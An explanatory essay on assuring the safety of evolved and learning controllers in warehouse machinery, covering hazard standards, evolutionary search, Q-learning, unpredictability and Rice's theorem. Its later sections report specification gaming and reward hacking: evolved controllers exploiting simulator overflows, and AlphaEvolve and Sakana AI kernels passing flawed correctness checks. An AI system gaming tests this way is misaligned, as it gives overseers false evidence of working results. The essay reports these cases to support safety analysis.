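# Evolved and Multi-Agent Machinery: Why Its Behaviour Is Hard to Predict and How Its Safety Can Be Assured

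## Machines, evolved controllers and learning agents

Most industrial machines follow a controller that an engineer wrote. A controller is the program or circuit that turns a machine's sensor readings into movements. Controllers can also be evolved or learned. An evolutionary algorithm scores many candidate designs, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. A learning agent is a controller that changes its own behaviour in response to a reward signal or data. With both methods, a person still decides what counts as good performance, but a computation determines how the machine achieves it.

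Many of these machines work in groups. Networked machinery means machines that affect one another through communication, shared software or shared space. A fleet of robots in one building may interact in all three ways.

Consider a warehouse in which fifty vehicles carry pallets. Each has a top speed of 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and takes 0.3 s to react. An evolutionary algorithm produced the steering controllers in simulation. The routing policies keep learning while the vehicles work (a policy is the rule, learned or evolved, that fixes what an agent does in each situation). People walk in the aisles. From top speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking $a$, a vehicle needs

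$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2 \times 0.3 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 2.6 \text{ m}$$

to come to rest, and 2.3 s to do it. At half the speed the distance falls to 0.8 m.

### How engineers make an ordinary machine safe

A hazard is a potential source of harm to people. The EU's Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to list the hazards, eliminate them where possible, control those that cannot be eliminated, and record any that remain in the documentation, according to *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning* (Steijn, Janssens and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Dutch labour ministry.

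The international standard ISO 12100 provides the method. IDEC, a maker of industrial control components, explains that the designer identifies every reasonably foreseeable hazard over the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, estimates the risk of each separately, and judges whether that risk needs reducing. Risk here combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The standard does not cover damage to property, according to *Safety of machinery*, ISO's catalogue page for the 2010 edition and the draft that will replace it. It therefore applies to a vehicle that pins someone against a rack, but not to the expense of a gridlocked aisle. Because the procedure starts from a list of reasonably foreseeable hazards, it depends on someone being able to foresee them.

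Designers reduce risk in a fixed order, set out in a handbook on machine controls by the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (IFA, 2017). They first try to remove the hazard, for instance by lowering the top speed or giving people their own aisles. They then add protective measures against any hazard that remains, such as a scanner that triggers the brakes. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last.

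The scanner and brakes together carry out a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk and whose failure raises it. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the insurers' umbrella body DGUV to the main standard for safety-related machine controls, lists what a designer must now specify for each safety function. For the warehouse vehicle, the triggering event would be a person inside a set distance, the required reaction a full stop, and the permitted response time at least 2.3 s if the vehicle may be at top speed. The designer must also define the operating modes in which the function is active and the conditions for a restart.

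### How reliable a safety function has to be

According to IFA, the reliability that ISO 13849-1 requires depends on whether the likely injury is irreversible, whether the operator is in the danger zone often or for long periods (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether the person can still avoid the accident. A decision tree called the risk graph maps these factors to one of five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

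A loaded vehicle can kill or maim, and people use the aisles all day. Under these conditions, the graph reproduced by the compliance publisher Certifico gives level d if a person can get out of the way under some conditions and level e if escape is scarcely possible. DGUV explains that, under the 2023 edition, escape counts as scarcely possible if the danger arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or the person cannot perceive the danger. A narrow aisle between continuous racks would therefore require level e for the stopping function.

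Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, listed below from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. IFA matches these ranges to safety integrity levels (SILs), the parallel scale in standards for electrical and electronic control systems. The third column converts each range into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | SIL |
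|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The figures apply to one safety function on one machine. If all fifty vehicles are at the weak end of level d, the fleet's expected rate is 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 2.3 years of round-the-clock work. A dangerous failure causes an injury only if someone is in the way when the vehicle fails to stop.

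The rates measure random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. IFA distinguishes these from systematic faults, which are in the system from its design onwards and include wrong dimensioning, errors of logic and, in large part, faulty software. The standard prescribes measures to avoid and control systematic faults, graded by performance level, but these measures don't produce a failure rate. The table therefore doesn't cover a case where every component of a vehicle works but its evolved or learned steering controller turns into an occupied aisle.

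DGUV notes that the standard's software chapter contains no specific requirements for programs that use artificial intelligence. The standard's rules on changing safety-related parameters by software cover manual changes by authorised people and exclude automated changes. A designer can avoid both gaps by keeping the evolved or learning part out of the safety function and using separate, conventional parts to stop the machine. The reliability calculation then excludes steering and routing, though they still determine how often the machine has to be stopped for safety.

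### One generation of an evolutionary search

Suppose the steering controller is a small neural network that takes in scanner readings and outputs a speed and a turning angle. Two hundred numbers, called weights, determine everything it does, so each candidate controller is a list of these numbers. The search begins with, say, 100 random lists, most of which drive the vehicle into a wall or leave it stationary.

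One generation then runs like this:

1. The simulator lets each candidate drive for ten simulated minutes.
2. A fitness function, the score by which the algorithm ranks candidates, turns each run into a single number. Let it be pallets delivered minus five times the number of collisions. A candidate with twelve pallets and one collision scores 7. One with nine pallets and no collision scores 9 and ranks higher.
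3. The algorithm keeps the best twenty candidates and deletes the other eighty.
4. It makes eighty new candidates from the survivors. Mutation copies a parent and adds a small random amount to each weight, $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the parent's list of weights, $\varepsilon$ a list of random numbers and $\sigma$ the size of the step. Crossover takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another.
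5. Survivors and offspring form the next population of 100, and the cycle restarts.

Five hundred generations of this add up to 500,000 simulated minutes, nearly a year of continuous driving, much of it under bad controllers. Running these tests on real vehicles would be slow, expensive and dangerous, so researchers usually evaluate candidates in simulation.

The engineer writes the fitness function, the simulator and the layout of the network, but the 200 numbers that evolution produces have no comments or stated purpose. Selection also depends only on the score, so the algorithm gives two controllers with a score of 9 the same rank, however differently they would steer in a situation that did not occur in the simulated ten minutes.

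### One update of a learning agent

Evolution compares finished runs of many candidates, whereas a learning agent usually adjusts one policy in small steps as it gains experience. Steijn and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a process in which positive and negative feedback gradually strengthens the right associations between input and output.

Q-learning, a standard method, shows the mechanism with little machinery. The agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it corrects that estimate:

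$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new situation, $\gamma$ the weight on later rewards and $\alpha$ the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

A vehicle is at a junction where aisle 4 and aisle 7 both lead to its destination. The reward is minus the travel time in seconds. The stored estimates are −40 for aisle 4 and −45 for aisle 7, so the policy selects aisle 4. Today aisle 4 is busy, and the vehicle takes 20 s to reach the next junction, where the best estimate for the rest of the trip is −30. With $\gamma = 1$, the new total is −20 − 30 = −50, which is 10 worse than the stored estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent changes the stored estimate by a tenth of that difference, from −40 to −41.

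The route has not changed yet. But if aisle 4 stays that slow, the seventh such update takes its value below −45, and from then on the policy sends vehicles down aisle 7. Only a stored number has changed, not the program. If all fifty vehicles share one table, seven updates can arrive within minutes, and the whole fleet then changes route together.

In practical versions, the agent sometimes tries an action other than the one it currently rates highest, because it cannot correct its estimate for an aisle that no vehicle enters. Where a building has too many situations for a table, these versions use a neural network to produce the estimates, or the policy itself, and the learning rule adjusts the network's weights.

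### When the learning stops, and how many machines it touches

The evolutionary search for the steering controller ended in the simulator, so the 200 weights that an inspector tests are the weights that later drive the vehicle. The routing policy, however, keeps changing after the machine has been put to use, which is called in-service adaptation. This difference affects everything a manufacturer might do before sale. Steijn and colleagues aimed their proposed requirements mainly at machines that learn while in operation, because they expected new risks there, and much less at machines that learn only during design. A systematic fault is usually understood to date from the design, but with in-service adaptation it may arise months after delivery.

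Some systems fall between the two. A manufacturer can collect data from machines in the field, retrain the controller in its own offices and send out a new version, which then stays fixed until the next one. (European law has a term of its own, "self-evolving behaviour", whose scope lawyers and engineers dispute.)

The number of machines matters separately from when they learn. Fifty vehicles with frozen controllers still influence one another when they share an aisle. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that is not written into any single member's rules, and it is routine in warehouses. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division on predicting the movements of its warehouse robots, attributes congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves to the coupling between hundreds of robots. Amazon's storage robots and package-sorting robots have similar dimensions and dynamics, but the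 two groups behave differently. Parked shelves constrain movement on storage floors, while congestion can build up on sorting floors when many parcels head for the same drop-off point.

### What is in industrial use

Learned control of single machines has reached commercial warehouses. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reported that the robotics company Nomagic runs a vision-language-action model on live sites. This type of neural network turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. Nomagic says the model halved the number of times people had to step in because of the robot. This is a vendor's figure reported in the trade press, and it concerns productivity more than safety.

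The evidence for whole fleets is less settled. In 2025 Amazon announced its millionth robot, spread over more than 300 facilities, and said that its DeepFleet model would coordinate the fleet and improve travel time by 10%. The technical paper claims less. It tests whether models can forecast fleet movements, and it presents uses beyond simulation as an eventual hope. The best model overall, trained on about 5 million robot-hours, predicted 60 seconds ahead on seven warehouse floors held out of the training data. Its error in the share of time that robots lose to congestion was 3.4%, but its predicted paths lay on average 8.7 m from the true ones, even after the best alignment in time. Such a forecast could help a traffic planner, but it would be of no use for keeping a vehicle with a 2.6 m stopping distance clear of a pedestrian, and Amazon does not propose it for that. Amazon also says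 that DeepFleet will keep improving as it learns from more data, but does not specify whether the model changes in service or between versions.

Learned routing in the narrower sense was still in simulation in early 2026. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network by reinforcement learning to decide which robots go first, and used a conventional algorithm to plan the paths. They combined the two partly because the advantage of machine learning over search-based planning "remains inconclusive". According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* (2026), the hybrid delivered about 25% more packages per robot than the methods it was compared with, in simulated warehouses not used in its training. Symbotic, a warehouse automation firm, funded the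 work and supplied two of the authors. MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment".

Of the three, evolved controllers have been studied in laboratories the longest but have the least evidence of industrial use. In the early 1990s Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada in Lausanne evolved controllers for a small robot called Khepera, and a group at the University of Sussex did the same for a robot on a gantry. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack at Brandeis University built the first robots with evolved bodies around 2000. The recent systems from Amazon, Nomagic and the MIT group all use learning from data or reward instead. The fifty-vehicle warehouse is therefore somewhat ahead of documented practice in its evolved steering and continuously learning routing policies, but its crowded aisles and coupled vehicles are already ordinary.

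## What it means for a machine's behaviour to be unpredictable

An engineer in the fifty-vehicle warehouse can predict a vehicle's position a tenth of a second ahead to within 20 cm, because its top speed is 2 m/s, but she probably can't predict which aisle it will be in after ten minutes. A colleague with the routing table and the list of orders might be able to, while a visitor would struggle to predict even the vehicle's next turn.

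Whether a machine's behaviour is unpredictable depends on what the observer knows about the machine and its surroundings, the model used to calculate a forecast from this knowledge, and the time horizon of the forecast. The behaviour is unpredictable if the forecast's error at that horizon is larger than the observer can accept. *Predictability and Chaos* (2003), an encyclopedia article on weather forecasting, states that uncertain knowledge of the present makes any forecast uncertain, but that even an imperfect model can give a useful estimate of that uncertainty.

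### Why forecasts fail

Some machines are random by design. A routing agent, for example, may try a randomly chosen aisle on one trip in twenty. Nobody can predict which trips will be detours, but their total number is easy to estimate. In 1,000 trips there will be about 50, usually between 37 and 63.

Chaos looks similar from outside but involves no chance. Newberry (2021), in *What is chaos?*, describes it as the amplification of tiny changes in the present until long-term prediction fails. The standard mechanical example is the double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another. If $e_0$ is the error in measuring its starting position, the error after time $t$ grows roughly as

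$$e(t) = e_0\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad\text{so the forecast lasts}\qquad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{e_0},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest acceptable error and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast small errors grow. Suppose errors grow tenfold every second. An observer who measures the starting angle to 0.1° and can accept an error of 10° has a forecast for two seconds. An instrument a thousand times better extends that to only five.

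The mathematician John D. Cook notes that chaotic systems still allow exact predictions in the short run and statistical ones in the long run. Werndl (2009), in *What are the new implications of chaos for unpredictability?*, is more precise about the long-run limit, stating that events far enough in the past become almost irrelevant to the probability of the event one wants to predict. The system is still deterministic, which Werndl defines to mean that two solutions that agree at one time agree at all future times.

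Opacity is a separate reason that a machine's behaviour can be hard to predict. The engineer has all 200 weights of the evolved steering controller and can calculate exactly how it will respond to any one scanner reading. But she has no shorter description of what the weights do, such as "it keeps right and slows down near people", so she cannot say how the vehicle will behave in situations she has not calculated.

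A forecast can also fail because nobody stated the conditions under which the machine had to work. Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, reports experiments with evolved electronic circuits at very low temperatures. The circuits' behaviour and scores changed with temperature, although the fitness function stayed the same. Sekanina explains that the fitness function had not taken temperature into account. Such incomplete specification can affect even a circuit that an engineer fully understands.

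Emergent behaviour requires several machines. For example, the vehicles in a warehouse might all follow a one-line rule to give way to traffic from the right. If four vehicles reach a crossing at the same moment from four sides, each waits for the one on its right and none ever moves. They stay stuck because they all obey the rule, although it contains no instruction to stop permanently.

One machine can have all of these problems at once, and they need different remedies. More statistics help with randomness but do little for opacity. Better sensors let us forecast a chaotic system slightly further ahead, but they don't help if the requirements failed to cover cold conditions.

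### The emergence test and "unsurprising surprise"

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, give engineers a way to recognise when they are in this territory. Their emergence test, developed with Mathieu Capcarrère, has three conditions:

1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1.
2. Observation: an observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
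3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer.

For the steering controller, L1 consists of weights, scanner readings and motor commands, and L2 of phrases like "avoids obstacles". Ronald and Sipper conclude that evolved robots pass the test. They note that the fitness function is usually written in L2, so the engineer specifies the behaviour she wants to see and leaves the L1 description to the search. (Their label is wider than group behaviour, since a single robot can earn it.)

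People are easily surprised, so the test depends on how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to explain what she sees. It fades within a minute for the four vehicles at the crossing, but may last for years with the 200 weights.

Two hypothetical commissions show the practical difference. In the first, an engineer lays painted tracks for a mail cart in an office building. She understands the geometry and the cart, so she expects no surprises, which Ronald and Sipper call unsurprise. In the second, she evolves a robot that picks up litter at night. In tests it removes 72% of the items it finds, and the client is delighted, but she cannot fully explain its strange paths across the floor in terms of sensors and motors. If the client wants it to work in another building, her only option is to evolve it again there.

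Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the engineer expected to be unable to explain the robot, and the surprise stays within well-defined bounds. They reserve "surprising surprise" for cases that leave the observer utterly taken aback. Safety depends heavily on who defined the bounds and how. The 72% measures litter, so the client cannot learn from it what the robot does when it meets a night cleaner.

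They also distinguish problems during design from problems after sale. An evolutionary search may need many runs and may fail, which uses up the manufacturer's time and money but doesn't affect the customer. A behavioural anomaly in a product on the market, however, can injure someone. To address this risk, they call for extremely rigorous testing. They consider it the only acceptable way to gain confidence in such a product, because it lacks the well-understood theory that engineers use to determine where a classical design can be trusted.

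The test's weakness as a safety tool is that it measures the relation between an observer and a machine. The same controller can pass for one engineer and fail for another, and a toy can pass as easily as a forklift. A company can use the test to identify when it needs a stricter review, as Ronald and Sipper suggest, but not to determine whether the machine is dangerous.

Sekanina approaches the same gap from computer science. An engineer can specify the behaviour of an evolved device beforehand and usually obtain a device that shows it, but in general cannot explain why its internal workings produce the result, even when the device meets its specification perfectly. With an ordinary computer, an abstract model exists before anyone builds the hardware, and the engineer can match each physical state to a step in that model, but an evolved circuit has no such model.

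Even the claim that a device satisfies its specification needs care when the device has too many possible inputs to test. One of Sekanina's evolved image filters has 72 binary inputs, which allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations, but the fitness function scored it on only 64,516 input patterns. For a conventional filter, the designer's model would give reasons to expect the untested combinations to work too, but those reasons are largely missing for this one.

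### Predicting behaviour and bounding it

A machine can be unpredictable and still be safe. An example is a double pendulum with two light rods of 0.5 m and a 1 kg weight at the end of each, released from rest in the upright position inside a steel cage whose walls are 1.2 m from the pivot. After a few seconds no observer can forecast its position, but neither weight can move more than 1 m from the pivot, so a visitor can safely stand beside the cage all day.

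The reason is a pair of bounds, limits that behaviour stays within whether or not anyone can predict it. No part of the pendulum can get more than 1 m from the pivot, because that is the length of the two rods together. Nor can its kinetic energy exceed what the weights gain by falling from their highest to their lowest positions:

$$E_{\max} = mg\,(1\text{ m} + 2\text{ m}) = 1 \times 9.81 \times 3 \approx 29\text{ J}.$$

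The engineer has to check that the joints hold, that the mesh would stop a weight if one came loose, and that nobody can open the door while the pendulum swings, none of which requires her to predict how the pendulum will move.

A predictable machine can still be dangerous. A press that closes every two seconds is highly predictable, but without a guard it can crush a hand. Predictability helps people keep out of the way, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

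The engineer can set a bound without knowing what the controller will do, but she does need to know what could hurt people. She chose a cage because she knew that a swinging weight can hit someone. If the pendulum also gave off toxic fumes, the cage would not protect people from them, however strong it was.

The pendulum is also easy to enclose because it has no work to do outside its enclosure. A warehouse vehicle has to travel where people walk, so instead of a fixed cage it needs an onboard monitor that triggers the brakes when someone comes too close. Stopping can itself create a hazard if the vehicle blocks an emergency exit.

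### An argument that some machines cannot be shown safe

The case against evolved and interacting control can now be put as an argument in six steps.

1. A manufacturer may deploy a machine only after showing that hazardous behaviour is absent or rare enough.
2. The manufacturer can show this only by foresight, by testing, by proof, or by a limit that holds whatever the controller does.
3. Evolved and interacting control defeats foresight.
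4. Testing cannot reach the required failure rates.
5. Proof does not scale to such controllers.
6. No enforceable limit covers every hazard.

Therefore, for some such machines, nobody can show in advance that they are safe.

The argument looks valid, but as worded it has two gaps. One is in step 6. That no single limit covers every hazard is true and harmless, because a manufacturer can combine a speed cap, a scanner and a fence. The argument needs the stronger claim that some machine has a serious hazard which all its limits together leave uncovered. Foresight, testing and proof must also fail for that same hazard on that same machine. Write $F$, $T$, $P$ and $L$ for success by foresight, testing, proof and limits, and $H(m)$ for the hazards of machine $m$. Safety is shown if

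$$\forall h \in H(m):\quad F(m,h) \lor T(m,h) \lor P(m,h) \lor L(m,h),$$

so the conclusion requires at least one pair $(m,h)$ for which all four are false. If testing fails for one hazard and limits fail only for another, nothing follows.

The other gap is in step 2, which doesn't allow for a manufacturer combining methods. Suppose tests show that a controller steers towards a person about once in 100 hours, and an independent stopping function fails on one such occasion in 100,000. Together they give one dangerous event in 10 million hours, a rate that neither the tests nor the stopping function would establish alone. Step 2 must therefore read "by one of these methods or a combination of them", and steps 3 to 6 must rule out the combinations too.

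With these repairs the argument is valid. Step 1 is a rule about conduct that requires the machines in question to stay out of service, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. We still need to determine whether the premises are true, and evidence can bear on each of them.

| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1. No deployment without a showing of safety | A defensible rule that admits machines on other grounds, such as a supervised trial with people who have accepted the risk |
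| 2. Only four methods, alone or combined | A further kind of evidence that carries weight without relying on any of the four |
| 3. Foresight fails | Engineers who write down what such controllers will do in new situations and are right time after time |
| 4. Testing falls short | A test method that supports rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour or lower within a manufacturer's time and budget |
| 5. Proof does not scale | A completed proof for a controller of working size, including its sensors and the machines around it |
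| 6. Limits leave hazards uncovered | A set of limits that covers every hazard, including those that stopping creates, and leaves the machine useful |

A single good counterexample would refute premise 3, 4 or 5 as a general claim, but not necessarily the conclusion. Because the conclusion concerns only some machines, it would still follow if the weaker premises were all true of one machine, and it is compatible with most evolved controllers being assurable.

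### What Rice's theorem adds

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved a result that seems to offer a shortcut to premise 5. As computer scientists now state it, if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Never drives into a closed aisle" is such a property.

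The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a given vehicle program will ever enter the closed aisle. For any program $A$, we can write a vehicle program that first runs $A$ with the motors off and then, if $A$ finishes, drives into the aisle. This vehicle program is safe exactly when $A$ never finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

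*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but this does not settle whether it is safe. Watching a program can confirm a violation, but no finite period of watching is enough to show that every safe program is safe.

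Turing's undecidability result does not imply that a particular machine will behave unpredictably, although *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues partly from it that sufficiently powerful AI models will. Rice wrote that there will be "special methods for particular functions". Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, likewise stress that Rice's theorem concerns an *arbitrary* program, and that engineers can build systems from parts with proven properties.

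Real controllers also have finite memory. A machine with $M$ bits has at most $2^M$ states, so if it runs without outside input it must eventually repeat one, and after that it can do nothing new. A checker could in principle follow it until then, but $2^M$ steps are too many for all but tiny memories. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take about that many steps for some programs. The steering network is simpler, because it performs a fixed calculation and always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that one could check such a network on every input, but 100 scanner distances of 10 bits each give $2^{1000}$ inputs, or about 10³⁰¹. They mention a more tractable alternative, which works through the regions into which the network divides its inputs.

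The worst cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and among the programs whose status he could settle, a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. He concludes that the obstacle arises in adversarially constructed programs rather than typical ones. Random programs of that length are very different from controllers selected by evolutionary search, so these results are weak evidence about warehouse vehicles. But they count against using the theorem to predict what engineers will meet. Premise 5 has to rest on how hard it is to verify real controllers.

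Limiting a machine's behaviour avoids the theorem, because a monitor can block a forbidden movement during the run without classifying the program. Melo and colleagues describe a version for any model that is certain to finish its calculation, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. The difficulty is then to write a second program that recognises every harmful output.

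## How evolutionary search satisfies the score and misses the intention

Writing a fitness function is hard for much the same reason as writing a program to recognise every harmful output. The function has to give a low score to everything the engineer doesn't want, including behaviour she has never imagined. If it gives a high score to some unwanted behaviour, it is misspecified, and a candidate that scores well for this reason is an exploit.

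### Why selection finds loopholes

The warehouse score was pallets delivered minus five times the number of collisions. Suppose the simulator counts one collision each time a new contact begins. A vehicle that scrapes along a rack for the whole aisle then adds only one collision, as does a vehicle that pins a dummy pedestrian against the rack and keeps pushing. The engineer will probably not think of either case when she writes the formula, because she has her own meaning of "collision" in mind rather than the simulator's counting rule.

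The search can find such a vehicle without anyone having thought of it. Over 500 generations it tries about 40,000 different controllers, 100 at the start and 80 new ones each time. If one new controller in 10,000 happens to benefit from the way the simulator counts, the chance that at least one turns up is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{40{,}000}\approx 98\%.$$

A person who watched every controller for its ten simulated minutes would need more than three working years.

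Selection then multiplies the exploit. Take a population of 1,000 in which one candidate is an exploit and leaves 20% more offspring than the others. Its odds start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so exploits become the majority once

$$1.2^{\,n} > 999, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.2} \approx 37.9,$$

or after 38 generations. After 20 generations they still make up less than 4% of the population, so an engineer who looks at a handful of candidates will most likely miss them. After 50 they make up 90%.

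The calculation does not account for exploits being lost by chance. If the number of offspring varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution, a single copy's line dies out about 69% of the time, and the search has to find the exploit again. An exploit is more likely to survive in the warehouse search, which always keeps its best twenty candidates and gives each an average of four offspring. An exploit that outranks everything else and passes to all its offspring would go from 1 copy to 5, then 25, then the whole population of 100, in three generations.

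Genuine improvements spread in the same way as exploits, so an engineer cannot tell from a rising score which of the two she has. Exploits may also be easier to reach. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, observes that a loophole in the measure is often functionally simpler than the intended solution. One of its examples shows how much simplicity matters even when nobody has made a mistake. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution needs a delicate balance between the wheels, and very few controller settings produce it. Far more settings produce a robot that spins its way to the light, and the search often returned one of these. The spinning robots were also more robust.

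### Three cases close to machinery

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the gear that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the controller varies the pressure on two drums attached to it. In simulation, a candidate scored well if it stopped the aircraft with little mechanical stress on the airframe, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. When a controller braked with enormous force, the simulator produced a number too large for the computer's memory to hold. The number rolled over to zero, and zero force earned a perfect score. On a real deck, such a controller would have applied the greatest force available to the aircraft. Feldt noticed the problem because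 the results were so good so early, and he might well have missed it if the overflow had improved the scores by only a few per cent.

The second case concerns a six-legged robot that Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted to keep walking after damage. They first evolved a large repertoire of gaits in simulation, using an algorithm that looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could exist in which all six feet touched the ground 0% of the time, but the search found one. A video showed the simulated robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution and not as a misspecified score, since the robot did walk and the physics was sound. It would still matter to someone assessing hazards, because anyone who took "no foot on the ground" to mean that the robot was stationary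 would have been wrong.

In the third case, a search collected controllers for a robot arm to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Some of the evolved controllers instead hit the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions. In a factory, an engineer might have removed "dropped load" from the list of hazards because the gripper was disabled, even though the arm could still carry a load.

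These accounts show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises practitioners, but that estimate doesn't give a rate per search. A sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, adds 26 selected accounts from machine learning more widely, 16 of them new, and has the same limitation.

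### When a language model proposes the changes

Mutating the steering controller means adding random numbers to its weights. In newer systems, the candidates are computer programs, and a language model rewrites the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such system, AlphaEvolve, works on mathematical problems. The model receives some of the best programs so far and edits them, a fixed piece of code scores the results, and the cycle repeats. Because most of the edits make sense as code, AlphaEvolve can do with thousands of proposals what took an earlier system millions.

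Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the scoring code checks it only at 1,000 points. A candidate can then dip below zero between two points and still pass. Some of the exploits that language models write are stranger. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One user reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A random change to a number is very unlikely to produce anything like that.

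In the most public case, Sakana AI announced in February 2025 an evolutionary system that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics processors, with claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company conceded that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check.

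*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write such kernels, describes a flaw of this sort in the benchmark KernelBench. The test ran a trusted reference program before the candidate, and the candidate's output went into memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output therefore passed, because the correct values for the rest were already there. Running the candidate first removed the flaw.

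Sakana's own researchers later measured how much such flaws mattered. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the large difference between them is only a rough measure of the exploits' share.

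Language models also write reward functions for robots. A system called Eureka proposes a batch of reward functions, trains a policy with each and refines the most promising. It cannot define good performance for itself, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out, so it needs an outside performance measure or human feedback. Both the evolved reward and the measure that ranks the rewards may be wrong. *EvoNav* (2026), a method for robot navigation, saves computing time by ranking its first reward functions with analytical rules, without training a policy. In the Eureka-style search in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the language model builds the simulated task and the evaluator before it designs the reward, so if it misinterprets the task, the same error can enter all three.

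These cases partly support the argument's third premise, that foresight fails. Nobody predicted the elbow gait or the redefined length, but people who have run many searches can predict that exploits will appear, and often what kind. AlphaEvolve's developers listed the common patterns, and a language model used that list to check each experiment before it started. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the check was effective at finding familiar exploits, but new ones still emerged regularly during the runs.

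### Penalties, limits and repeated repairs

The warehouse score already includes a penalty for collisions, but the penalty is too small. A controller that moves 18 pallets and has one collision scores 13, so it ranks above a controller that moves 12 pallets and has none. The engineer can raise the penalty from 5 to 1,000, or disqualify every candidate that collides. Early in the search, however, most of the vehicles that avoid collisions are the ones that don't move, so disqualification would leave mostly stationary vehicles to select from.

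Neither change helps much with rare events. Suppose a controller causes one collision in 100 hours and delivers one more pallet per run than a controller that never collides. In a ten-minute run, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 600. The dangerous controller therefore scores higher in about 599 comparisons out of 600, however large the penalty. The engineer could score each candidate on thousands of runs, but the search would take thousands of times as long.

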